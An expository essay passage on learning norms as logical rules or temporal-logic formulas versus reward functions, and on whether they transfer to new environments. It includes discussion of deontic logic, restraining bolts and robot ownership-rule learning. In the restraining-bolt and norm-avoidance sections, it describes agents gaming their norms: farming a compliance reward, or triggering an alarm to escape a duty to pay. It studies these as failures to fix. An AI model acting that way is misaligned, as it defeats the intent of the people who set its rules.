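# Learning Norms as Logical Rules and Temporal-Logic Formulas, and Whether They Transfer Better than Reward Functions

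## Norms, rewards and the meaning of transfer

A norm is a statement that some conduct is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, possibly only under a condition. Examples are "pay before you leave the shop" and "give care only to a patient who has consented". Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, argues that engineers are unlikely to succeed in writing down in advance all the norms that robots and other artificial agents should respect, because people hold a great many norms, perhaps too many to program by hand, and because norms vary between cultures and over time. An agent therefore has to learn at least some of them from what people tell it or what it observes them doing.

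Researchers have mostly represented learned norms in an agent as either reward functions or logical statements. A reward function assigns numbers to what happens, and the agent tries to maximize their total. A logical statement distinguishes behavior that complies with the norm from behavior that does not, for instance through a conditional rule or a formula about the order of events. Some researchers hold that logical statements transfer to new places and tasks better than reward functions do. Judging that claim requires being clear about what each form contains and what "transfer" means.

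### Environments, rewards and evidence

Most of this research models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. That probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a general policy may depend on the full history.

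A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. Such a reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard algorithms and characterised the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set is usually large, which is a persistent difficulty. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

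The usual evidence is a demonstration, which is a recorded sequence of states and actions by an agent that the learner assumes, sometimes wrongly, is following the norm. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated shop where a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and a caught shoplifter loses 100. Buying brings a net 30, while stealing brings an average of 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. Ignoring a small charge for time spent in the shop, theft therefore pays better whenever that chance is below 30 per cent. A learner that applies IRL to such an agent's behaviour will learn to shoplift. A second source of evidence is a correction, in which a person tells the learner that a particular action was forbidden or allowed. People can also state a norm in words.

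Whatever the evidence, it rarely settles the matter, and some learners therefore keep a probability for each candidate norm. Bayes' rule governs how these probabilities change:

P(norm | evidence) = P(evidence | norm) × P(norm) / P(evidence).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the norm after the learner has taken the evidence into account.

### A norm about order, written as a formula

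For example, an MDP might model a shop with 20 locations, including the till, the doorway, and the mat just inside the doorway, where every visit starts. A customer can reach the doorway only by crossing the mat. The MDP's state records only the customer's location. For simplicity, standing at the till counts as paying. The norm is "no exit before payment".

A logical statement of the norm is built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. The shop has two propositions, *paid*, which is true only at the till, and *exit*, which is true only in the doorway. L(till) is therefore {paid}, L(doorway) is {exit}, and L maps each of the other 18 locations, including the mat, to the empty set. *Paid* marks the moment of payment, so it is false again one step later, when the customer has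 walked away from the till.

Each visit becomes a sequence of sets of propositions. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, is a language for describing such sequences. Its formulas combine propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and operators about time. Below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Operator | Reading | True at a given step when | In the shop |
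|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at the following step | X exit: the customer is in the doorway one step from now |
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later step | G ¬exit: the customer never leaves |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later step | F paid: the customer pays sooner or later |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that | (¬exit) U paid: the customer does pay, and does not leave before paying |
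| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is true | (¬exit) W paid: the customer does not leave before paying, and need not pay at all if they never leave |

The last row is the norm. The choice between U and W matters when a customer browses forever without paying. That customer violates (¬exit) U paid, which requires paying at some point, but complies with (¬exit) W paid, which only forbids leaving before paying. LTL has no operators for "obligatory" or "permitted"; the formula becomes a norm because the agent has to make it true.

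LTL formulas are defined over infinite sequences, but any recorded visit is finite. This matters little for this norm, because every breach happens at a definite step and nothing the customer does afterwards can undo it. But no finite recording can show that a formula such as F paid is false, since the customer might still pay after the recording ends.

### Why a reward on location cannot encode the norm

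Suppose a designer can assign any reward to each move between the 20 locations. For a customer standing on the mat, the moves ahead and their rewards are the same whether or not the customer has been to the till, so the best action is also the same. Rewards that make leaving the best move for a customer who has paid also make it the best move for a thief, and a penalty on the doorway large enough to stop the thief also stops the honest customer. The closest the designer can get is to make leaving and staying exactly equal in value, which still does not prevent theft.

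A bonus at the till does not help, because a customer who returns to the mat after visiting the till faces the same rewards as before, and a bonus that justified one trip justifies another. A huge penalty on the doorway does secure obedience in a sense, but only by keeping customers from leaving at all. Anyone who holds this norm takes for granted that customers may leave after they pay.

Arnold and colleagues prove the same point with three states. Proposition p is true in state A, q is true in B, and both r and s are true in C. From A and C the agent can only go to B, and from B it can go to A or C. One norm requires that p be followed immediately by q and then by r. Another requires that s be followed immediately by q and then by a state where r is false. At B, the agent must therefore go to C if it came from A, and to A if it came from C. But any Markovian reward has an optimal stationary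 policy that takes one fixed action in each state, and any fixed action at B repeatedly breaks one of the norms. A policy that chooses between A and C with equal probability still breaks a norm half the time.

These examples are tiny and were chosen to make the point, but the limitation is general. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, for each of three ways of stating a task, there are pairs of environment and task that no Markovian reward captures. It also gives efficient procedures that construct a suitable reward where one exists and detect when none does. Rewards are therefore enough for some tasks in some environments. If the shop had a separate entrance, and the only path to the exit led past the till, a reward for reaching the exit would always produce lawful conduct, because the walls would prevent violations of the norm.

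### The automaton and the product MDP

The location leaves out one fact about the past, which an automaton supplies. An automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the propositions true at each step and changes its state accordingly. The automaton for (¬exit) W paid has three states: "not yet paid", "paid" and "violated".

The automaton starts in "not yet paid". If *paid* is true at the current step, it moves to "paid". If *exit* is true and *paid* is not, it moves to "violated". If neither is true, it stays where it is. No transition leads out of "paid" or "violated", so later steps cannot change the result. A visit complies with the norm exactly when the automaton never enters "violated". Every LTL formula has an automaton of this general kind, called a deterministic Rabin automaton, although for other formulas compliance may depend on which automaton states recur infinitely often. This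 test gives only a yes or no. To grade breaches, *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) introduces a violation cost, roughly the discounted number of time steps one would have to ignore for the formula to hold.

The product MDP runs the shop and the automaton side by side. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), where s is a location and q an automaton state. With 20 locations and 3 automaton states the product has 20 × 3 = 60 states. Writing δ(q, L(s′)) for the automaton state that follows q when the customer arrives in s′, the transition rule is:

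- the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′));
- otherwise it is 0.

The customer moves as before, and these moves determine the automaton state. Two of the 60 pairs, (till, not yet paid) and (doorway, not yet paid), can never occur because reaching either place immediately changes the automaton state.

The mat is now three states. From (mat, not yet paid), a step into the doorway leads to (doorway, violated). From (mat, paid), the same step leads to (doorway, paid). An agent can treat the two cases differently while using a stationary policy, since the difference is part of the present state. For the same reason, a reward can now encode the norm, for example by penalizing entry into any state marked "violated". A designer could have added a "has paid" entry to the state by hand, but the automaton does so mechanically. Kasenberg, Arnold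 and Scheutz (2018) point out in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that it stores exactly as much of the past as the formula requires. Storing the agent's whole history would also work in principle, but then no state would ever recur, and nothing the agent learned in one state would help it in another.

### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer is the use of something learned in one environment or task in another, without relearning it or with much less data. It covers several different kinds of change, and a norm that still works after one kind may not work after another. In the shop, the learned formula is (¬exit) W paid. IRL may return the learned reward as a table with one number per location, or as weights on features such as "at the till" and "in the doorway", which play much the same role as propositions.

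When the layout or the dynamics change, the formula and its automaton stay the same. If the agent moves to a shop with 35 locations, a till at the back and a slippery floor, it builds a new product of 105 states and plans again. For this it needs the new transition probabilities and someone to mark the new till and doorway. A table of rewards for the old 20 locations is useless in the new shop. Weights on features do carry over, but they still contain no information about the past. If the demonstrations came from a shop where every path to the exit passed the till, a reward for reaching the exit explained them perfectly, but in the new shop it will lead the agent to leave without paying. Those demonstrations are also a poor guide for a formula learner, because nobody in the original shop could have left without paying.

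A reward function can fail when only the environment's dynamics change. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that should maximise its chance of reaching a goal without touching a bad state. The agent can either cross or gamble. Crossing takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal, so crossing always fails. Gambling takes it safely to the goal with probability 1 − p and traps it in a bad state for ever with probability p, so gambling is the better choice for every p below 1. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives −r, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. Gambling then has a higher expected return than crossing only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. When p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 is enough. When p is 0.3, no penalty works, because the trapped agent incurs it at every step, and raising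 r lowers gambling's return further below crossing's. The formula (¬bad) U goal ranks gambling first in both cases. Littman and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward's lack of memory, since a reward that could penalise only the first bad state would express the task.

The goal may change while the norm stays the same. Suppose the agent that learned from people buying bread must now collect a parcel. If the norm is a separate formula, the agent can pursue any new goal within it. Arnold and colleagues propose this separation, with the agent maximising reward over only those actions that satisfy its norms as far as possible. In their example, a three-by-three grid has two goal squares, and a norm against entering the nearer one makes the agent go to the other even if the forbidden square gives a higher reward. A reward function learned from people buying bread combines the wish for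 bread and the duty to pay in a single set of numbers. Removing the wish while keeping the duty requires knowing which part is which, and the demonstrations may not show this because many different reward functions explain them equally well.

Adding new stock to the shop does not affect (¬exit) W paid, because the formula does not mention goods, whereas a reward function that has learned a value for bread has none for the new items. Adding a second customer can cause a problem for the formula. If *paid* becomes true whenever anybody pays, the formula allows one customer to leave without paying once another has paid. Each person needs a separate pair of propositions and a separate copy of the formula. The norm keeps the same form, but someone has to notice that it needs copying and specify which payment belongs to which person. A reward with a feature for "a customer is in the doorway" has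 the same problem, because the feature does not distinguish between customers.

Finally, the vocabulary may change. In a shop without a till, where customers pay by telephone as they walk around, no location carries the label *paid*. The automaton can then never reach "paid", so every exit counts as a violation and an agent that obeys the formula never leaves. A reward weight on "at the till" also has no effect there. The old formula works again once an engineer supplies a new labelling function that ties *paid* to the payment message on the telephone, and a state that records the message. The old vocabulary may also have been too small. The formula (¬exit) W paid forbids visitors to leave without paying, even if they have taken nothing. Exempting such visitors requires a proposition such as *carrying goods*, which cannot be defined from *exit* and *paid*.

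### The claim under test

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* that representing norms in logic has three advantages over using reward functions. Logic can express temporally complex norms that Markovian rewards cannot capture. Norms in logic are also more interpretable than reward functions, which people find hard to understand. Finally, they generalise better to new worlds, "provided that those worlds share a basic set of propositions", while reward functions can be hard to generalise.

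The shop example supports the part of the claim about temporal complexity, at least against rewards on the bare environment state. The proviso considerably narrows the part about generalisability. It excludes changes of vocabulary, and it covers new objects and people only to the extent that the old propositions still describe them. That leaves mostly new layouts, new dynamics and new goals. The 2018 paper asserts that norms generalise to these but does not measure it. Its experiment concerns the relative weights of conflicting norms, and the learner acts in the same three-by-three grid in which it observed the demonstrator. In the conclusion of their 2017 paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz had instead attributed generalisability to inverse reinforcement learning, and representational power and interpretability to temporal logic.

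Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but they were comparing it with the policy. A policy learned in one shop lists what to do at each location and becomes useless when the shelves move, while an agent with a reward function can plan again. Formulas could therefore transfer better than rewards even if rewards transfer better than policies.

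Whether formulas transfer better than rewards depends heavily on the kind of reward function they are compared with. A reward function that only assigns a number to each location does worse than (¬exit) W paid in any new shop, but it also lacks the labels that the formula's user has supplied. A fair comparison would give the reward learner the same propositions as features, and a stricter one would also let it add memory to the state.

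## Obligation, permission, exception and repair

The formula (¬exit) W paid separates lawful visits to the shop from unlawful ones, but it has no term for duty. It does not specify what a customer who has already left without paying should do, and it has no exception for one who runs out during a fire. Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, deals with such cases. Georg Henrik von Wright gave it its modern form in 1951.

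Its operators are O p ("it is obligatory that p"), F p ("it is forbidden that p") and P p ("it is permitted that p"). Any one of them is enough to define the other two:

- F p means O ¬p, so forbidding something is the same as requiring its opposite.
- P p means ¬O ¬p, so something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.

Writing prohibitions as O ¬p leaves the letter F free to mean "eventually", as it does in temporal logic. Standard deontic logic, the simplest system of this kind, defines the operators using ideal worlds, in which everyone does everything they should. O p is true when p holds in every ideal world, and P p is true when p holds in at least one. The system also assumes that O p implies P p, so O p and O ¬p cannot both be true.

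"It ought to be that p", written O p, differs from the LTL formula G p, "p always holds". G p is false if p fails even once, but O p can remain true when p fails, and a violation is the combination of O p and ¬p. For example, a thief who has left the shop without paying was still obliged to pay. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) shows what goes wrong when a designer ignores this difference. If "A is forbidden" is written as G ¬A, then "A is forbidden and someone has done A" becomes G ¬A ∧ A. This formula is false in every possible run, so a rule about what to do after a violation could never take effect.

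### Chisholm's puzzle

Such rules express contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect only when someone has violated another obligation. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot handle them. His example concerns a man, here called Jones, whose neighbours need help.

| Premise | In standard deontic logic |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | O go |
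| 2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O (go → tell) |
| 3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬go → O ¬tell |
| 4. He does not go. | ¬go |

The four English sentences are consistent and none follows from the others, but their formulas are inconsistent. By premise 1, Jones goes in every ideal world. By premise 2, he tells his neighbours in every ideal world where he goes, so O tell is true. But premises 3 and 4 give O ¬tell. The logic does not allow both, so it makes an ordinary lapse impossible.

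Rewriting premise 2 as go → O tell removes the contradiction but makes the premise trivial. Jones does not go, and a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true, so "If Jones goes, he ought to burn the house down" would also be true. Rewriting premise 3 as O (¬go → ¬tell) also removes the contradiction, but this formula already follows from premise 1. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional about his staying at home is trivially true there, and the ideal worlds cannot determine what he should do if he stays at home.

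### Conditional obligations and defeasible rules

One response is to rank worlds from better to worse and introduce a conditional obligation, O(q | p), "q is obligatory given p", which is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. Suppose the best worlds are those where Jones goes and tells, the next best are those where he does neither, and the worst are those where he does only one of the two. Then O go, O(tell | go) and O(¬tell | ¬go) are all true, even though Jones stays at home. However, O(q | p) and p together no longer guarantee that q is obligatory outright, so Jones, sitting at home, needs a further principle to determine which obligation to act on.

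Another response is to use defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides them. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) uses a logic with defeasible rules, strict rules that have no exceptions, and "defeaters" that can block a conclusion but never establish one. A ranking settles some of the conflicts between rules. To show that p is obligatory, the reasoner must find a rule for p whose conditions are met, then check that every rule for the opposite either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule for p.

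Jones's duties become three defeasible rules: he ought to go; if he goes, he ought to say he is coming; if he does not go, he ought not to say he is coming. He does not go, so the second rule does not apply, and the reasoner derives that he ought to go and ought not to say he is coming. These conclusions are consistent, and the duty to go remains in force even though he is violating it. But if the second rule's condition were the duty to go rather than the fact of going, that rule would apply too, and someone would have to rank it against the third.

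### Can LTL express permission and repair?

Governatori's paper extends the criticism of LTL to permissions, using a fictional Privacy Act modelled on Australian law. The act forbids an organisation to collect personal information without a court order. Destroying illegally collected information before accessing it excuses the collection. The act also forbids collecting medical information unless the organisation is permitted to collect personal information.

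Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses collecting the personal information but does not make it permitted, so collecting the medical information was still illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed, although he calls this only a "pseudo empirical" check.

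He then translates the act into LTL. Prohibiting A becomes G ¬A. Permission is the absence of a prohibition, so permitting A becomes ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A, "A will happen at some point". The clause about medical information therefore becomes two statements, "if personal information is never collected, neither is medical information" and "if personal information is collected at some point, so is medical information". The organisation did collect personal information, so both statements are true of it. Its conduct satisfies the whole translation, including a special operator for compensation, even though the lawyers consider that conduct illegal.

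Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this translation, since "permitted" and "will happen" mean completely different things. They write A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. Their formula for an illegal run is

F (¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))).

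The formula describes illegal runs, in which at some point there is no court order and the organisation either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. A second formula describes runs that comply fully, and a third describes runs that comply only because the organisation made amends. Every run fits exactly one of the three, and the formulas classify the disputed case as illegal.

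Governatori anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that one could work out which runs are lawful and then write formulas for them, but he considers this useless because people would already have done the legal reasoning. He also says that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic, so it is not a defect of LTL alone. The reply shows that LTL can separate lawful from unlawful conduct under this act, but it does so by replacing "unless permitted to collect personal information" with "unless there is a court order". If a new clause permitted hospitals to collect personal information, someone would have to find and rewrite every affected formula. With rules, adding that permission would be enough, and the hospitals' permission to collect medical information would follow.

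### Exceptions in the shop

The same difference matters when an agent takes a norm from one shop to another. Suppose the new shop offers free samples and has a fire alarm. The norm might then consist of these rules:

- An item that a customer has taken and not paid for counts as unpaid goods.
- A free sample is an exception to that definition.
- A customer carrying unpaid goods must not leave.
- A fire alarm suspends the ban on leaving.
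- Anyone outside with unpaid goods must pay for them or bring them back.

A customer eating a free cube of cheese is not carrying unpaid goods, so neither the ban on leaving nor the duty to pay applies. During a fire, a customer with a full basket may leave, but must then pay or return the goods. A thief has the same duty, because the rule depends on where the goods are, not on whether anyone did wrong. The Privacy Act needs a different kind of rule, because an organisation that collected information lawfully should not have to destroy it. The duty to destroy must therefore depend on a violation, and Governatori calls such a duty compensatory.

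LTL can also include the exceptions. The formula (¬exit ∨ alarm) W paid allows an unpaid exit whenever the alarm is ringing, and a proposition for unpaid goods would cover the samples. But each exception changes the formula, whereas in the rule set it is a separate line. Neither form includes an exception that nobody has stated or demonstrated. An agent that learned (¬exit) W paid from demonstrations without alarms would still wait to pay before leaving during a fire.

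### Imposing norms on reinforcement learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. In most methods for making such agents obey explicit norms, people write the norms and the agent learns only how to act under them. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about both the supervisor and the restraining bolt described below, and propose a method that learns obligations by observation instead. Experiments on imposed norms can therefore show whether an agent can follow a logical norm, but not whether it could have learned one.

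Neufeld and colleagues' normative supervisor works on an agent that has already been trained. At each step it translates the situation and the norms into defeasible rules, passes them to a theorem prover, and removes the actions the rules forbid. The agent's policy then picks the best remaining action. If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor counts how many rules each action satisfies and violates, and keeps the actions with the best balance.

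The researchers tested the supervisor on a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is forbidden. The agent's only actions are moves such as "north", so extra rules specify when a move counts as eating a ghost. In 100 games without the supervisor, an agent following one policy ate an average of 0.89 blue and 0.81 orange ghosts per game. With the supervisor, it ate none, and its average score fell from about 1,504 to 1,212. Much of that loss was unavoidable, since the highest possible score is 2,170 with ghost-eating and 1,370 without.

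When the ban covered only blue ghosts, the agent still occasionally ate one. Sometimes it was cornered, and sometimes it reached a ghost at the same moment as the pellet that makes ghosts edible, so the ban did not yet apply when it chose its move. The researchers found these cases in the supervisor's logs and added a norm against entering the risky places. The violations stopped, and the average score fell from about 1,414 to 1,336. The researchers could change the norms without retraining the agent because the norms were separate from its policy.

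A supervisor that only filters actions cannot make the policy plan ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) therefore uses the supervisor during training, when the theorem prover's output determines whether the agent is punished. She reports that this works regardless of the size of the punishment. But running a theorem prover after every training step takes a lot of computation, and the method does not cover norms about time.

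### Restraining bolts

The restraining bolt takes less computation and does handle time. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and named it after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It attaches rewards to formulas written in a version of LTL for finite runs. The agent then learns in the product MDP built from its environment and these formulas.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewarding compliance can backfire. An agent that is nowhere near a tree complies with "do not cut wood from trees" at every step, so it can earn more by wasting time. In one example, a merchant gathers goods to sell at a market. With a discount factor of 0.9, no compliance reward works, because it would have to be above 103.14 to stop the merchant cutting wood and below 59.99 to stop the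 merchant lingering among bandits to collect the reward for as long as possible.

Their normative restraining bolt punishes violations instead. It also gives each norm its own penalty, which contrary-to-duty obligations require. If "never enter a dangerous area, and if bandits attack you there, hand over your goods" is written as a single LTL formula, anyone who obeys the first part automatically obeys the second, and anyone who breaks the first part has broken the whole formula whatever they do next. The same redundancy spoiled one of the repairs to Chisholm's puzzle. Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and a separate penalty of 120 for not handing over the goods during an attack. The merchant gave up its goods in the one dangerous area it had to cross and avoided a second area that it didn't have to enter.

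An exception is encoded as a reward that cancels a penalty. The merchant receives a penalty of 100 for cutting wood, but also a reward of 100 if it has no wood yet. After training, it cuts wood exactly once.

These norms pair a logical condition with a numerical penalty, and the condition may transfer when the penalty does not. A formula about bandits may still describe the right conduct on a new map, but a penalty of 5 may be too small if the dangerous route there is more profitable. A Robohub article about a later version, ordered normative restraining bolts, says that normative bolts need trial and error to set the penalties and retraining when the norms change. The later version treats each norm as a separate objective.

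Under a strict order of importance, if every route carries some risk of breaking the most important norm, the agent may ignore its task and all other norms to reduce that risk very slightly. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, therefore let a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a tiny loss on a major one. They apply the method to Pac-Man with neural networks and search for suitable penalties by sampling.

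### Obligations derived from value

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) keeps the agent's task in the reward function and puts the norm in a separate constraint. Constraints can include probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without first entering a hazard". The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint. In each state, it discards actions that make success too unlikely and looks for a better action among the rest.

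Without random exploration, the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a policy that no single permitted change would improve, and a much better policy may exist. In a test environment with six states, the algorithm ran 100 times at each of several levels of random exploration. With the 0.85 constraint, it found the best permitted policy in only 42 of the 100 runs even at the most successful level.

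The method's logic, expected act utilitarianism, makes norms less distinct from rewards. Under this logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds under all the actions with the highest expected value. Every obligation therefore depends on some measure of value, though not necessarily the task reward. Makarova and Abbas never construct that measure. They point out that if no step-by-step reward can express it, someone would need a logical statement to specify which histories are valuable, even though the obligation was supposed to follow from that value.

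### Advisors that argue

The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses advisors that represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the law. Each advisor contributes arguments, some of which attack others. An argument stands if accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it. In the shop, "the alarm is ringing" would attack "customers must pay before leaving", and "this is only a drill" would attack the alarm argument and restore the norm. The advisors' verdict on which norms apply then guides the agent's training.

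Someone still has to supply the norms and arguments or find a way to extract them. The thesis includes an algorithm, ARIA, that learns from labelled examples which arguments attack which, so at least the exceptions don't have to be written by hand. ARIA averaged 91.5 per cent accuracy on six data sets, but these covered subjects such as medical diagnosis, votes in Congress and types of wine. It reached 98.4 per cent on a separate set of human judgments about which people a self-driving car should spare. These tests measure classification and do not show that an agent can learn a norm by watching people follow it.

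### Norm avoidance

Exceptions give an agent a new way to misbehave. If a fire alarm suspends the duty to pay, an agent that wants free groceries can set off the alarm. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call this norm avoidance, in which the agent follows the formal rules but defeats their purpose. Alcaraz gives the example of a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, becomes late and then speeds. The thesis also mentions reports that some people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they would be allowed outside.

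The thesis defines norm avoidance for a single step from one state to the next. Something must have cancelled the norm, and the agent must be acting against what the norm would have required. There are two excusing conditions:

- something outside the agent cancelled the norm, and the agent has no way to reach its goal while complying with it;
- the norm was cancelled on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

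As worded, the definition counts a step as avoidance if either condition fails. The accompanying explanation suggests instead that meeting either condition is enough to excuse the step. This makes better sense, because a customer fleeing a fire that someone else started should not also need to have been pursuing another goal to be excused.

Alcaraz's simplest remedy, Lex, has the agent first minimise violations, then minimise conduct against norms that it cancelled itself, and only then maximise reward. The agent counts as responsible for cancelling a norm if another available action would have made the cancellation less likely. An agent that sets off the alarm therefore gains nothing by leaving with the groceries, because Lex ranks avoiding that conduct above any reward.

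The thesis tests the remedies on six small deterministic examples. Lex limits the basic cases of avoidance but can fail when a second, fully compliant route to the goal exists. If a blocked road suspends the ban on driving on the pavement, Lex does not favour a longer lawful route over the pavement. A second version, Lex-C, adds a preference for the most compliant route that still reaches the goal.

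Responsibility in this sense depends on what the agent caused, not on why it acted. An agent that raises the alarm because it has seen a fire is as responsible as one that raises it to get free groceries, and Lex would keep both inside if they had not paid. A third version, Lex-O, excuses an agent that cancelled a norm while pursuing another goal by compliant means. It would let the agent that saw a fire leave, provided a designer had listed warning people about fires among its goals.

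## Learning rules from corrections, instructions and observed behaviour

People wrote down every norm that the Pac-Man agent and the merchant had to follow, but an agent can also learn rules from evidence. The standard technique, rule induction, looks for rules that cover the forbidden cases in the evidence but not the allowed ones. A rule covers a case if all its conditions are true of that case. The search typically starts with a rule that has no conditions, and so forbids an action everywhere, and adds conditions until the rule covers no allowed cases. If some forbidden cases are still uncovered, the learner starts another rule for them.

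Most induction algorithms assume a large, fixed set of examples, but a robot working among people gets its examples one at a time. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, adapted rule induction to this situation and ran the resulting algorithm on Baxter, a two-armed robot. They chose ownership because a single remark about it can teach a robot several things. If a robot reaches for a mug and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot learns that Casey owns the mug, that it must not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

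The system separately stores the probability that each person owns each object, a list of permissions and bans for individual objects, and a set of general rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any". Here "trash" means throwing something away and "any" means any person the system knows of. The general rules only forbid actions, and the robot treats everything else as allowed.

"OwnedBy" is a predicate, a statement with a blank that any object can fill to make a proposition. The rule therefore applies to an umbrella left in the shop this morning as well as to the objects in the robot's training, whereas a ban on throwing away one particular mug covers only that mug. The robot still has to judge whether the predicate is true of the new object. If it is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and knows of no other possible owner, the rule evaluates to 0.75, and the robot leaves the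 wallet alone only if that figure exceeds a threshold the user sets.

### From one correction to a rule

Suppose such a robot is tidying the shop, and Ana is the only customer it knows of. A blue leaflet lies on a bench, and the shopkeeper has told the robot it may throw the leaflet away. The robot puts the probability that Ana owns the leaflet at 0.1. It then reaches for a blue umbrella on the same bench, and Ana says, "Stop, that's mine." The robot accepts that the umbrella is hers, so it now has one forbidden example, the umbrella, and one allowed example, the leaflet.

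To cover a forbidden example, the system starts with the empty rule and searches for conditions to add that keep the example covered while minimising the "false positive value", the total certainty with which the rule wrongly forbids allowed things.

| Candidate rule | Certainty that it forbids throwing away the umbrella | False positive value, from the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| forbid trash | 1 | 1 |
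| forbid trash if isColored blue | 1 | 1 |
| forbid trash if inArea bench | 1 | 1 |
| forbid trash if ownedBy any | 1 | 0.1 |

The robot selects the ownership rule. If the rule's score is below a preset threshold, the robot adopts it and deletes any older rule that has become redundant. After only one correction, however, "Forbid trash if ownedBy Ana" scores equally well. A correction about somebody else's property would be needed to show that this rule is too narrow.

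A second routine corrects a rule that wrongly covers allowed examples. Ana might point to her broken umbrella in the recycling corner and tell the robot to throw it away. The routine searches for a narrower version of the rule that covers the umbrella and as few forbidden examples as possible, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any and inArea recycling". It subtracts this from the original rule, leaving a ban on throwing away owned things anywhere except the recycling corner.

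The remaining two routines handle rules that people state outright, so a single sentence can give the robot a usable rule. When someone states a ban, the system adds conditions until the ban excludes the examples it already knows to be allowed, then adopts it. When someone states a general permission, the system narrows it to exclude the known forbidden examples, then subtracts it from the existing bans. Tan and colleagues justify this narrowing by how people talk. "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean "while I'm using it", but it almost never means "don't touch anybody's stuff".

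Because of the same caution, an earlier permission given by mistake will weaken a correct instruction. If narrowing cannot bring the conflict below the threshold, the routine does not add the instructed rule.

### Working back from a ban to an owner

A robot that already has the ownership rule can use it to infer who owns an object. If someone forbids the robot to throw away an unclaimed object, the object probably has an owner. Tan and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each possible owner owns it, treating the ban as evidence.

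Suppose the robot also knows of Ben, and gives an unclaimed blue umbrella a probability of 0.3 of being Ana's and, independently, 0.2 of being Ben's. Under the ownership rule, the prior probability of a ban is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If Ana owned the umbrella, a ban would be certain, so after the ban the probability that she owns it is 1 × 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.68. The probability for Ben is about 0.45. These add up to more than 1 because the system allows joint ownership. If the robot also had a rule against throwing away anything blue, the ban would have been certain whoever owned the umbrella, and Ana's probability would stay at 0.3.

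An unexpected ban can also mean that the rules are incomplete. Ideally the robot would weigh the two explanations by assigning probabilities to whole sets of rules as well as to owners. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to choose the starting probabilities for rules, so they used a rough test instead. If more than 10 per cent of the permissions and bans people have given conflict with the current rules, the robot looks for new ones. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its estimates of who owns what.

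### Twenty blocks and a Baxter robot

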